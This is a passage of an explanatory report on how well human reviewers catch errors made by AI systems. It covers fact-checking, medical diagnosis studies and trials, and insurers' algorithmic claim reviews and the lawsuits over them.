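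These results are for systems that are now old, but a follow-up suggests that the problem persists with newer ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and drew on 420 mostly newer papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss in the earlier results disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

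The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this preprint, and the human checks on their work were small. Still, the preprint reached the same conclusion as the earlier analysis, using almost entirely different studies.

Some human-AI teams outperform the AI even when it is more accurate than the people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working alone answered just over a third of the quiz questions correctly, but they reached 81.7% when they could draw on AI answers. Picking the best AI on the team for each question, with hindsight, would have scored about 75%. Participants could compare answers from two AIs, so a disagreement may have served as a warning, which a reviewer who sees only one proposed mark doesn't get.

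Reviewers might also do better if they found out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that only ten gave participants feedback on the right answers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Among experiments in which the AI explained its output, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone if participants got feedback, and clearly fell short if they did not. No study varied the feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. If feedback does matter, some reviewers have little chance to learn from it. A radiologist may later see a biopsy result, but a visa officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person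 would have overstayed.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

If reviewers help on some cases and make errors more likely on others, an organisation could try to show them only the cases where they help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested this idea on fact-checking.

The researchers recruited 1,501 Americans online in July 2024 and asked each to judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. For each statement, they also saw a probability that it was true, derived from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true.

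Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. Whether they improved on the AI depended on the probability it gave. When it gave a probability of 50%, which favors neither answer, participants were right 62% of the time, so they added information. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

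Participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing any undue distrust of the AI would add only 0.1 points. Professional reviewers may differ. An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal also co-wrote, found that they distrusted the AI but were not overconfident.

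Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements it rated certain to be true than on those where it was undecided. This is consistent with their under-response, since someone can look less carefully and still give too much weight to what she finds. Putting in less effort made their own judgements only modestly worse, mostly on statements that the AI confidently called false.

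The researchers used these results to derive a rule under which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people, along with its assessment. In September 2024 they tested this rule against alternatives on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment every time | 72.3% |
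| The AI, every time | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident; otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident; otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% |

Dividing the work accounted for almost all of the gain. Showing people the AI's view of the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. That makes sense, because the AI's view adds little information when it rates a statement about as likely to be true as false. After controlling for whether the statement was true, people's judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's, so shared errors were probably less of a problem here than in the datasets Berger and colleagues studied.

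A law that requires a person to decide every case rules out dividing cases between people and the AI. Under that constraint, the best option was to show people the AI's assessment every time. A simplified version with three levels, like a traffic light, did just as well.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the same people would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people reviewed every one of its assessments, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, whereas the same people would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy slightly. The error formula predicts this pattern for a better model. The routing rule would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but they would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over Sol alone.

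Nobody has tested the Sol figures on real participants. The figures depend on the assumption that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. The answer key was also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

### The confident error

When cases are routed by confidence, nobody reviews the model's confident errors. If a well-calibrated model rates 1,000 statements 95% likely to be true, about 50 of them are false, and the rule accepts all 50. This can still be the best policy for overall accuracy, because people reviewing all 1,000 might change more than 50 right answers to wrong ones. It is harder to defend if the 50 errors are missed cancers or wrongful visa refusals. The method can give more weight to serious errors, but the experiment counted every error equally.

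The rule also depends on the model staying calibrated. If cases change slowly, an organisation can recalibrate the model using a sample of cases for which it knows the right answers. But a consulate gets no warning when a forger starts using a new template. The model may rate the new forgeries as genuine with high confidence because they don't resemble the forgeries it was trained on, and officers will then see only forgeries made with older templates. A model that is well calibrated across all applicants can also be poorly calibrated for a small group, such as people from a country with few applicants.

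*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies a safeguard in which experts evaluate a set of AI answers, and the organisation uses their verdicts to decide which answers to release and which to escalate to a person. The aim is to automate as much as possible while limiting the error rate among released answers. The main burden is then the experts' time, especially when errors are rare. If 1% of the marks a model is confident about are wrong, a school would have to check about 300 of them at random for a 95% chance of including at least one error, and the teacher would still have to notice it.

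## Do clinicians catch the errors of medical AI?

How often people catch AI errors is easier to measure in medicine than in education or diplomacy, because researchers can often compare a clinician's answer with a biopsy result or an agreed diagnosis. The rules for medical AI, however, mostly concern whether clinicians are able to check the AI's output, rather than how often they catch its errors.

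The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, describes what developers should disclose to meet this condition, including the data the software uses, how its method works and how well it did in testing. If a program recommends a blood thinner, for example, the physician should be able to see that it relied on the patient's age, irregular heartbeat and earlier stroke. She can then check those facts against the record and the recommendation against the treatment guideline.

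This test determines which software escapes device regulation. It doesn't require a clinician to carry out the review, or evidence of how many errors a review would catch. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads mammograms is a device however clear its explanations are. Some devices work without a reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease and no specialist reread the images at the point of care. The software detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and met the FDA targets set in advance.

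The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics says that people should not cede life and death decisions to AI. Leaving the final decision to a clinician protects patients from a model's errors only if the clinician notices those errors.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

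In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten mammograms served as training, and their suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the remaining 40 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
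|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rate. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, but they still missed over half. The false-correction rate, which is 100% minus the middle column, varied little, from 18% to 20%. Experience seems to have made radiologists better at recognising wrong suggestions without making them much more likely to reject correct ones.

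Over the 40 mammograms, these rates work out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced group. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%.

Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high on the scale. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Following a suggestion that is too high may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and following one that is too low may delay cancer treatment.

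The fall in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, but no group read the mammograms without AI suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the 79.7% above what the radiologists would have scored alone. A radiologist who rejected the AI's wrong category but chose another wrong one would also be counted as having missed the error.

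An eye-tracking study gives some idea of how these errors happen. Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Radiologists also fixated less often and for less time in these cases. This resembles the weak form of automation bias described by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which the person never properly consults the contrary evidence. The radiologists could already see the whole image, so a rule guaranteeing them that view would not have helped.

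Other research does include an unaided baseline. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Failing to notice that a system has broken down

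The EU AI Act expects reviewers to be able to notice when a system malfunctions, which is different from noticing a single wrong suggestion. A clinician who uses the same software every day might seem well placed to notice a malfunction.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. Forty-eight participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third and zero on the last. In the last set, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

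Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first set to 58.3% in the last. Every suggestion in the last set was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58.3% of the errors. That is better than in the mammogram experiment, but guessing would have caught 50%.

In the first set, where the system was 90% accurate, participants were less accurate than the system. In the other three they were more accurate than it, which means they corrected some of its errors, but they still did worse than people working without its suggestions.

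Afterwards, only 12.5% of the participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

Half the participants had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's, a procedure called cognitive forcing. This group was right on 52.1% of the last ten recordings, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's suggestion first, although the researchers had expected judging first to help. The size of this gap is uncertain with 24 people in each group and only ten recordings, but the study does not support the idea that judging first protected participants.

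Fatigue or harder recordings are unlikely to explain why the final answers got worse. The four sets always came in the same order, but the accuracy of this group's first judgements did not decline significantly across them. The mismatched pictures did not noticeably reduce that accuracy either. Participants had often identified the sound correctly and then changed their answer. In the last set, every switch to the system's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

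Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt their own judgement before they doubted the system. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided judgements fell sooner than trust in the system, even though those judgements remained about as accurate as before.

A physician who disagrees with an AI system in a single case can be reasonable to doubt their own judgment. Suppose the physician classifies about 80% of heart sounds correctly, the system really does classify about 96% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree about 22% of the time, and deferring to the system would be right in roughly 86% of those disagreements. But if the system began getting every recording wrong, they would disagree on about eight recordings out of ten. The physician could detect the change by counting disagreements, but might keep deferring if they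 judged each recording separately.

Hospitals and developers are better placed to do this counting than a busy physician, and Schlicker and colleagues recommend that they monitor systems for such changes. Poor performance can also go unnoticed in real care. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an independent evaluation found that it was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Its risk estimates had become less accurate, but this had not been noticed in routine use.

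### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can generate both a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it, which may make a mistake harder to spot than a wrong category on a scan. Physicians who know how these models fail might catch more of their errors.

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

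Independent physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

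These averages include three cases without planted errors, so they don't measure how much the wrong advice mattered when it appeared. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three was about twice the average gap.

Participants could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The course evidently did not fully protect them from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that flawed advice led to worse answers than good advice, but not that flawed advice was worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians, found higher scores when the screen also showed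 an estimate of each recommendation's accuracy.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a small Spanish trial with a better comparison. Thirteen family physicians spoke with simulated patients in 260 consultations. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it still generated suggestions but the physicians could not see them, so the researchers could find out how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

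The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where it was visible, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and physicians made the same mistake in 19 of them (40%). Counting matches alone would therefore have attributed many errors to the AI that physicians would have made anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 37, which is compatible with either serious overreliance or none.

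Seeing the AI's suggestions helped physicians overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was correct, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 82% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 64% if it was hidden, according to the trial's counts. Physicians therefore moved towards correct suggestions about as much as towards wrong ones, and they benefited because the suggestions were correct more often than wrong.

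The counts also allow a rough estimate of how often physicians caught the AI's errors. When physicians could see the assistant's suggestions, their first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations, and in 73 of those it matched a correct suggestion. They were therefore right in only about six of the 51 consultations in which the AI was wrong. Physicians who could not see the suggestions were right in about 14 of the 47 cases that the AI got wrong. These numbers are small, and the trial was not designed to compare them, but they suggest that physicians caught few of the assistant's errors and might have got more of those cases right without it.

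Most of the benefit came in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did somewhat worse with the assistant than without it. This fits the pattern that AI advice helps less where people already do well, although the researchers treat the result as exploratory. The unassisted physicians could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in ordinary practice. The assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI, is listed among the study's affiliations.

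### Screening with fewer readers

MASAI, a large trial in Swedish breast screening, is the strongest evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. According to Lund University, the AI in MASAI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but many no longer received a second reading.

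The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports. Sánchez brings together the results of its three main analyses:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
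| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of screen readings fell by 44%. Detection rose without an overall increase in false alarms, as measured by specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's latest report, mainly reports on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a woman has had a reassuring result. These figures are important for judging human review because, if radiologists had often missed cancers because the AI gave them a low score, more interval cancers should have appeared in the AI group. There were slightly fewer, and AI-supported screening was not worse by the trial's chosen standard. The difference was well within what chance could produce,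 so the result does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

However, MASAI did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. Its results combine the cancers that the AI helped radiologists find with any that it led them to miss, so a large number of extra detections could hide some misses. The AI's effects on breast cancer deaths and on overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) are also unknown.

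Colonoscopy trials support the same conclusion. In these trials, software marks possible polyps on the screen while the physician examines the bowel. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The physician can inspect a marked spot immediately, so a false alarm is easy to reject. Neither trial followed patients long enough to see whether fewer developed cancer.

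### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, reversed the usual roles by using AI to check clinicians' work. Its clinicians examine the patient and write their notes, while a language model called AI Consult runs in the background and checks for problems. In the first study, it showed green if it found nothing wrong, yellow for a warning and red for a serious safety concern, according to iAfrica. The clinician decided whether to change anything.

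*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Across all Penda's clinics, reductions of that size would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. To get these results, Penda had to install the software, fit its alerts into the visit and encourage clinicians to use them. OpenAI, whose model the system used, was a partner in the study and so had an interest in the outcome.

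A later randomised trial measured whether patients got better. It assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to use their record system with or without the AI. They treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, reviewers who did not know which group a record came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not statistically significant.

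The better decisions may still have helped patients. Only about 200 patients had a treatment failure, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Many illnesses in primary care also improve whatever the clinician decides. But ReachMD, a medical education outlet, rightly separates the improvement in documentation and planning from the clinical outcome, which did not measurably change. A hospital that counted only corrected notes would have reached a more favourable conclusion than one that tracked how its patients fared.

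In Penda's arrangement, clinicians can err by ignoring good AI advice as well as by following bad advice. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the first study, and that both deaths were considered potentially preventable if the clinicians had followed AI alerts. If the clinicians saw those alerts, their error was the opposite of automation bias. Frequent unnecessary alerts would make this error more likely, because clinicians would learn to dismiss alerts.

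### A chatbot that speaks to the patient first

In two hospitals in western China, a chatbot called PreA questioned patients before they saw a specialist. It then wrote a report with each patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists read the report before meeting the patient, so it could easily have influenced what they asked and concluded.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the chatbot PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot by themselves and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it. The specialists spent only about 15 seconds on each of the chatbot's reports.

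Tao and colleagues used a classifier to test whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. It did little better than chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

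It is good evidence against wholesale copying of the text, which should have left a recognisable style. It is much weaker evidence that the specialists caught errors. A specialist who accepted a wrong diagnosis once in 50 consultations, and recorded it in her own words, would hardly change the overall pattern of notes.

In a separate comparison, the chatbot's report agreed with the specialist's notes on 66.7% of diagnoses. They disagreed outright in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the report, and in the rest the specialist had left no note to compare. So where there was a note, the two agreed more than nine times in ten. As with the Durham police, agreement alone does not show whether the specialists followed the chatbot when it was wrong.

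### Why the results differ

Radiologists followed most wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment but did better with AI in MASAI. Both findings can be true because advice that is mostly right can improve overall results even if clinicians catch few of its errors, as in the Spanish trial. The error rate therefore explains much of the difference between the studies. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases.

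The order in which the clinician and the AI judge has a less clear effect. Penda's clinicians formed a view before the AI commented, and their decisions improved. The participants who classified heart sounds before seeing a suggestion abandoned their own answers too often. At Penda, the benefit came from clinicians who changed their minds when a mostly useful system flagged a problem, whereas the heart-sound participants needed to keep their first answers when the system failed. Judging first gives clinicians something to compare with the AI's output, but they still have to decide which to believe.

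A lack of time cannot explain the worst laboratory results. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the Pakistani physicians had an average of over 12 minutes per case, but both groups missed errors. In clinics, a lack of time may still limit checking. The Spanish physicians took about 11% (35 seconds) longer per consultation when they had the assistant, and the Chinese specialists had little more than three minutes for the whole conversation.

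The studies also asked clinicians to do different things. A specialist who has read a chatbot's report still has to question the patient and may learn something that contradicts the report, while a clinician who only has to approve a proposed diagnosis may never look for such evidence. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited by Liu and colleagues. A physician can easily inspect a marked polyp, but may have to work through the case again to check a diagnosis with six plausible supporting arguments.

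### What the laboratory studies may distort

In most of the experiments, researchers planted the errors, which can make catch rates look too high. A real model's errors tend to fall on cases that are hard for people too, whereas a competent physician has a fair chance of recognising a wrong label that an experimenter has attached to an ordinary heart sound. The Spanish trial used the assistant's own mistakes on difficult cases, and physicians caught only about one in eight.

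Planted errors can also exaggerate the harm that AI causes. When an error is planted in an easy case, the physician would probably have been right without it, so nearly all the lost accuracy is counted as harm from the AI. When the AI makes a real error on a hard case, the physician might have been wrong anyway, like the physicians who made the same mistakes as an assistant whose suggestions they couldn't see. Choosing unusually persuasive or serious errors would also make clinicians look worse at catching mistakes than they are.

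Studies in which the AI errs often probably make clinicians look more vigilant than they would be in practice, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms came from women with cancer because the researchers wanted to know how high prevalence affects radiologists. In the MASAI trial, screening found cancer in about six women out of 1,000.

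The same high error rates also make the total harm look larger than it would be in a hospital. If an AI is wrong about 30% of cases and clinicians miss 80% of its errors, 24% of all cases have an uncorrected AI error. If the AI is wrong about 2% of cases and clinicians miss 90% of its errors, the figure is 1.8%. So even if clinicians catch few errors in the laboratory, the rate of harm in a hospital can still be low, provided that the AI is accurate and stays accurate.

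The studies may understate how well clinicians review AI output because some participants were inexperienced. The heart-sound study's abstract calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, and nearly half of the 48 reported no professional experience. Experience made a large difference to the catch rate in the mammogram experiment, but Schlicker and colleagues found that it did not affect their results. Junior doctors also review AI output in real hospitals, so excluding trainees would make the results less representative of the people who may be on duty at night, even if it made them more representative of consultants.

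Finally, participants in these experiments could not harm a patient, so they may have tried less hard than they would at work and caught fewer errors. RSNA, a radiologists' society, quoted Dratsch as saying that users who feel accountable for their decisions may show less automation bias. Real clinicians can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, but they are tired, interrupted and short of time. A faint murmur is easier to notice through good headphones in a quiet room than on a busy ward. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

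Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce, but there is some for an older kind of automation. Electrocardiogram machines, which trace the heart's electrical activity, have long printed a diagnosis with the trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of those cases.

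Clinicians therefore caught about three-quarters of these errors, a much higher rate than in any of the experiments with planted or real AI mistakes. They may have learned from long use that the printed diagnosis is often wrong, and many can read the trace themselves. They have had less opportunity to learn where a new language model fails. Even with the electrocardiograms, missed errors led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting in 10% of cases.

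## What happens to human review when health insurers decide claims in bulk?

A doctor who reviews decisions for a health insurer has to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary under the patient's policy. She works from a file, with perhaps hundreds more waiting, whereas most of the clinicians in the studies above had a patient, a scan or a recording in front of them. A wrong denial can leave the patient without the treatment or with the bill.

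American health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment at two points. In prior authorisation, the patient's doctor asks the insurer for approval before giving the treatment. In claims review, the insurer decides whether to pay after the patient has had it.

### From submission to appeal

The steps are easiest to follow in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a pilot in traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. The pilot began in six states in January 2026 and introduced prior authorisation for a short list of services, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests for CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

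According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor's office sends a form with the patient's details and the codes for the procedure and diagnosis, along with supporting evidence such as visit notes, scans and earlier treatments. The company sees only what the office sends from the patient's full record.

The company then checks the request against Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, so a request that meets the criteria may go through without anyone reading it, but a clinician must review every refusal.

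The software determines what the reviewer sees. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the vendor CureIS Healthcare, describes a queue at a large insurer where each file arrives with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records the reviewer's name and the time. If someone later challenges a denial, most insurers can show that a person looked at the file, but far fewer can reconstruct the data and rules that person had at the time.

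In WISeR, doctors usually get an answer within three days. A doctor who wants to go ahead after a refusal must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs, and care denials* says that refusals often lack clear explanations, and that the company handling requests in Washington state shows updates only to the staff member who submitted the request.

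The doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. A formal appeal is possible only after Medicare has denied a claim, so a provider must first give the treatment and risk not being paid. In private insurance, patients can appeal earlier. *HB 2175* (2025), the Arizona Legislature's summary of a state bill, lists three levels of review that insurers must offer: an expedited review and appeal, an initial appeal, and a review by an independent outside reviewer.

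### Three thousand files a day

Suppose an insurer's software makes 3,000 recommendations a day and a doctor needs ten minutes to review each one properly. The reviews would take 500 hours a day, which would require 63 doctors working eight hours without a break. If each doctor can spend only six hours a day on reviews, the insurer needs 84 doctors.

If five doctors share 3,000 files a day, each has 600 to review, which leaves 48 seconds per file in an eight-hour day. If they spent ten minutes on each file, they would review 240 a day, or 8% of the total, and the other 2,760 would have to wait or go through unread.

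The insurer can reduce the doctors' workload by approving some requests automatically. If only 600 of the 3,000 recommendations are denials, five doctors have four minutes for each, and 13 doctors could give each one ten minutes. Some files also need less time than others. A doctor can confirm a duplicate bill in seconds but needs longer to decide whether an 84-year-old is ready to leave a nursing facility.

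### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of about 1.2 seconds on each claim the system had marked for denial, a rate of 3,000 claims an hour. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors must have approved most of these denials without opening the files.

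Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm called PxDx to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

The court has not decided who is right. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, while allowing them to amend those claims (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper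 claim denial lawsuit*). This shows a practical difficulty for patients, who may not know whether software played any part in their denial.

A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff and left two. By 24 August Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' brief asking the judge for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

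### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for stays in skilled nursing facilities. The patients suing UnitedHealth had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. They allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in place of doctors.

The main remaining claims are for breach of contract. Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The case therefore depends more on what UnitedHealth told its customers than on what the law requires of a reviewer. The insurer's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the question is whether it kept that promise.

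UnitedHealth says the suit rests on a "faulty premise" because it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In a March 2026 order, the court left that dispute for later but told the company to produce documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about care. These records could show whether employees were free to depart from the algorithm's estimate or were penalized for doing so.

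The order also cites an October 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This before-and-after comparison cannot show that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August 2026 the two sides were arguing about damages. The plaintiffs say they overpaid for insurance because they did not get the review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*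 (2026) argues that it is too late to do so.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

The best-known allegation about nH Predict is that most of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* reports an alleged reversal rate of more than 90% in a suit against an insurer it does not name. That rate covers only appealed denials, so even if it is accurate, it does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong.

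Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests and ten patients appeal, nine of them successfully. The reversal rate is 90%, but we can't tell from the appeals alone how many of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The share could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the 990 denials that nobody appealed were all correct, to 99.9%, if they were all mistaken.

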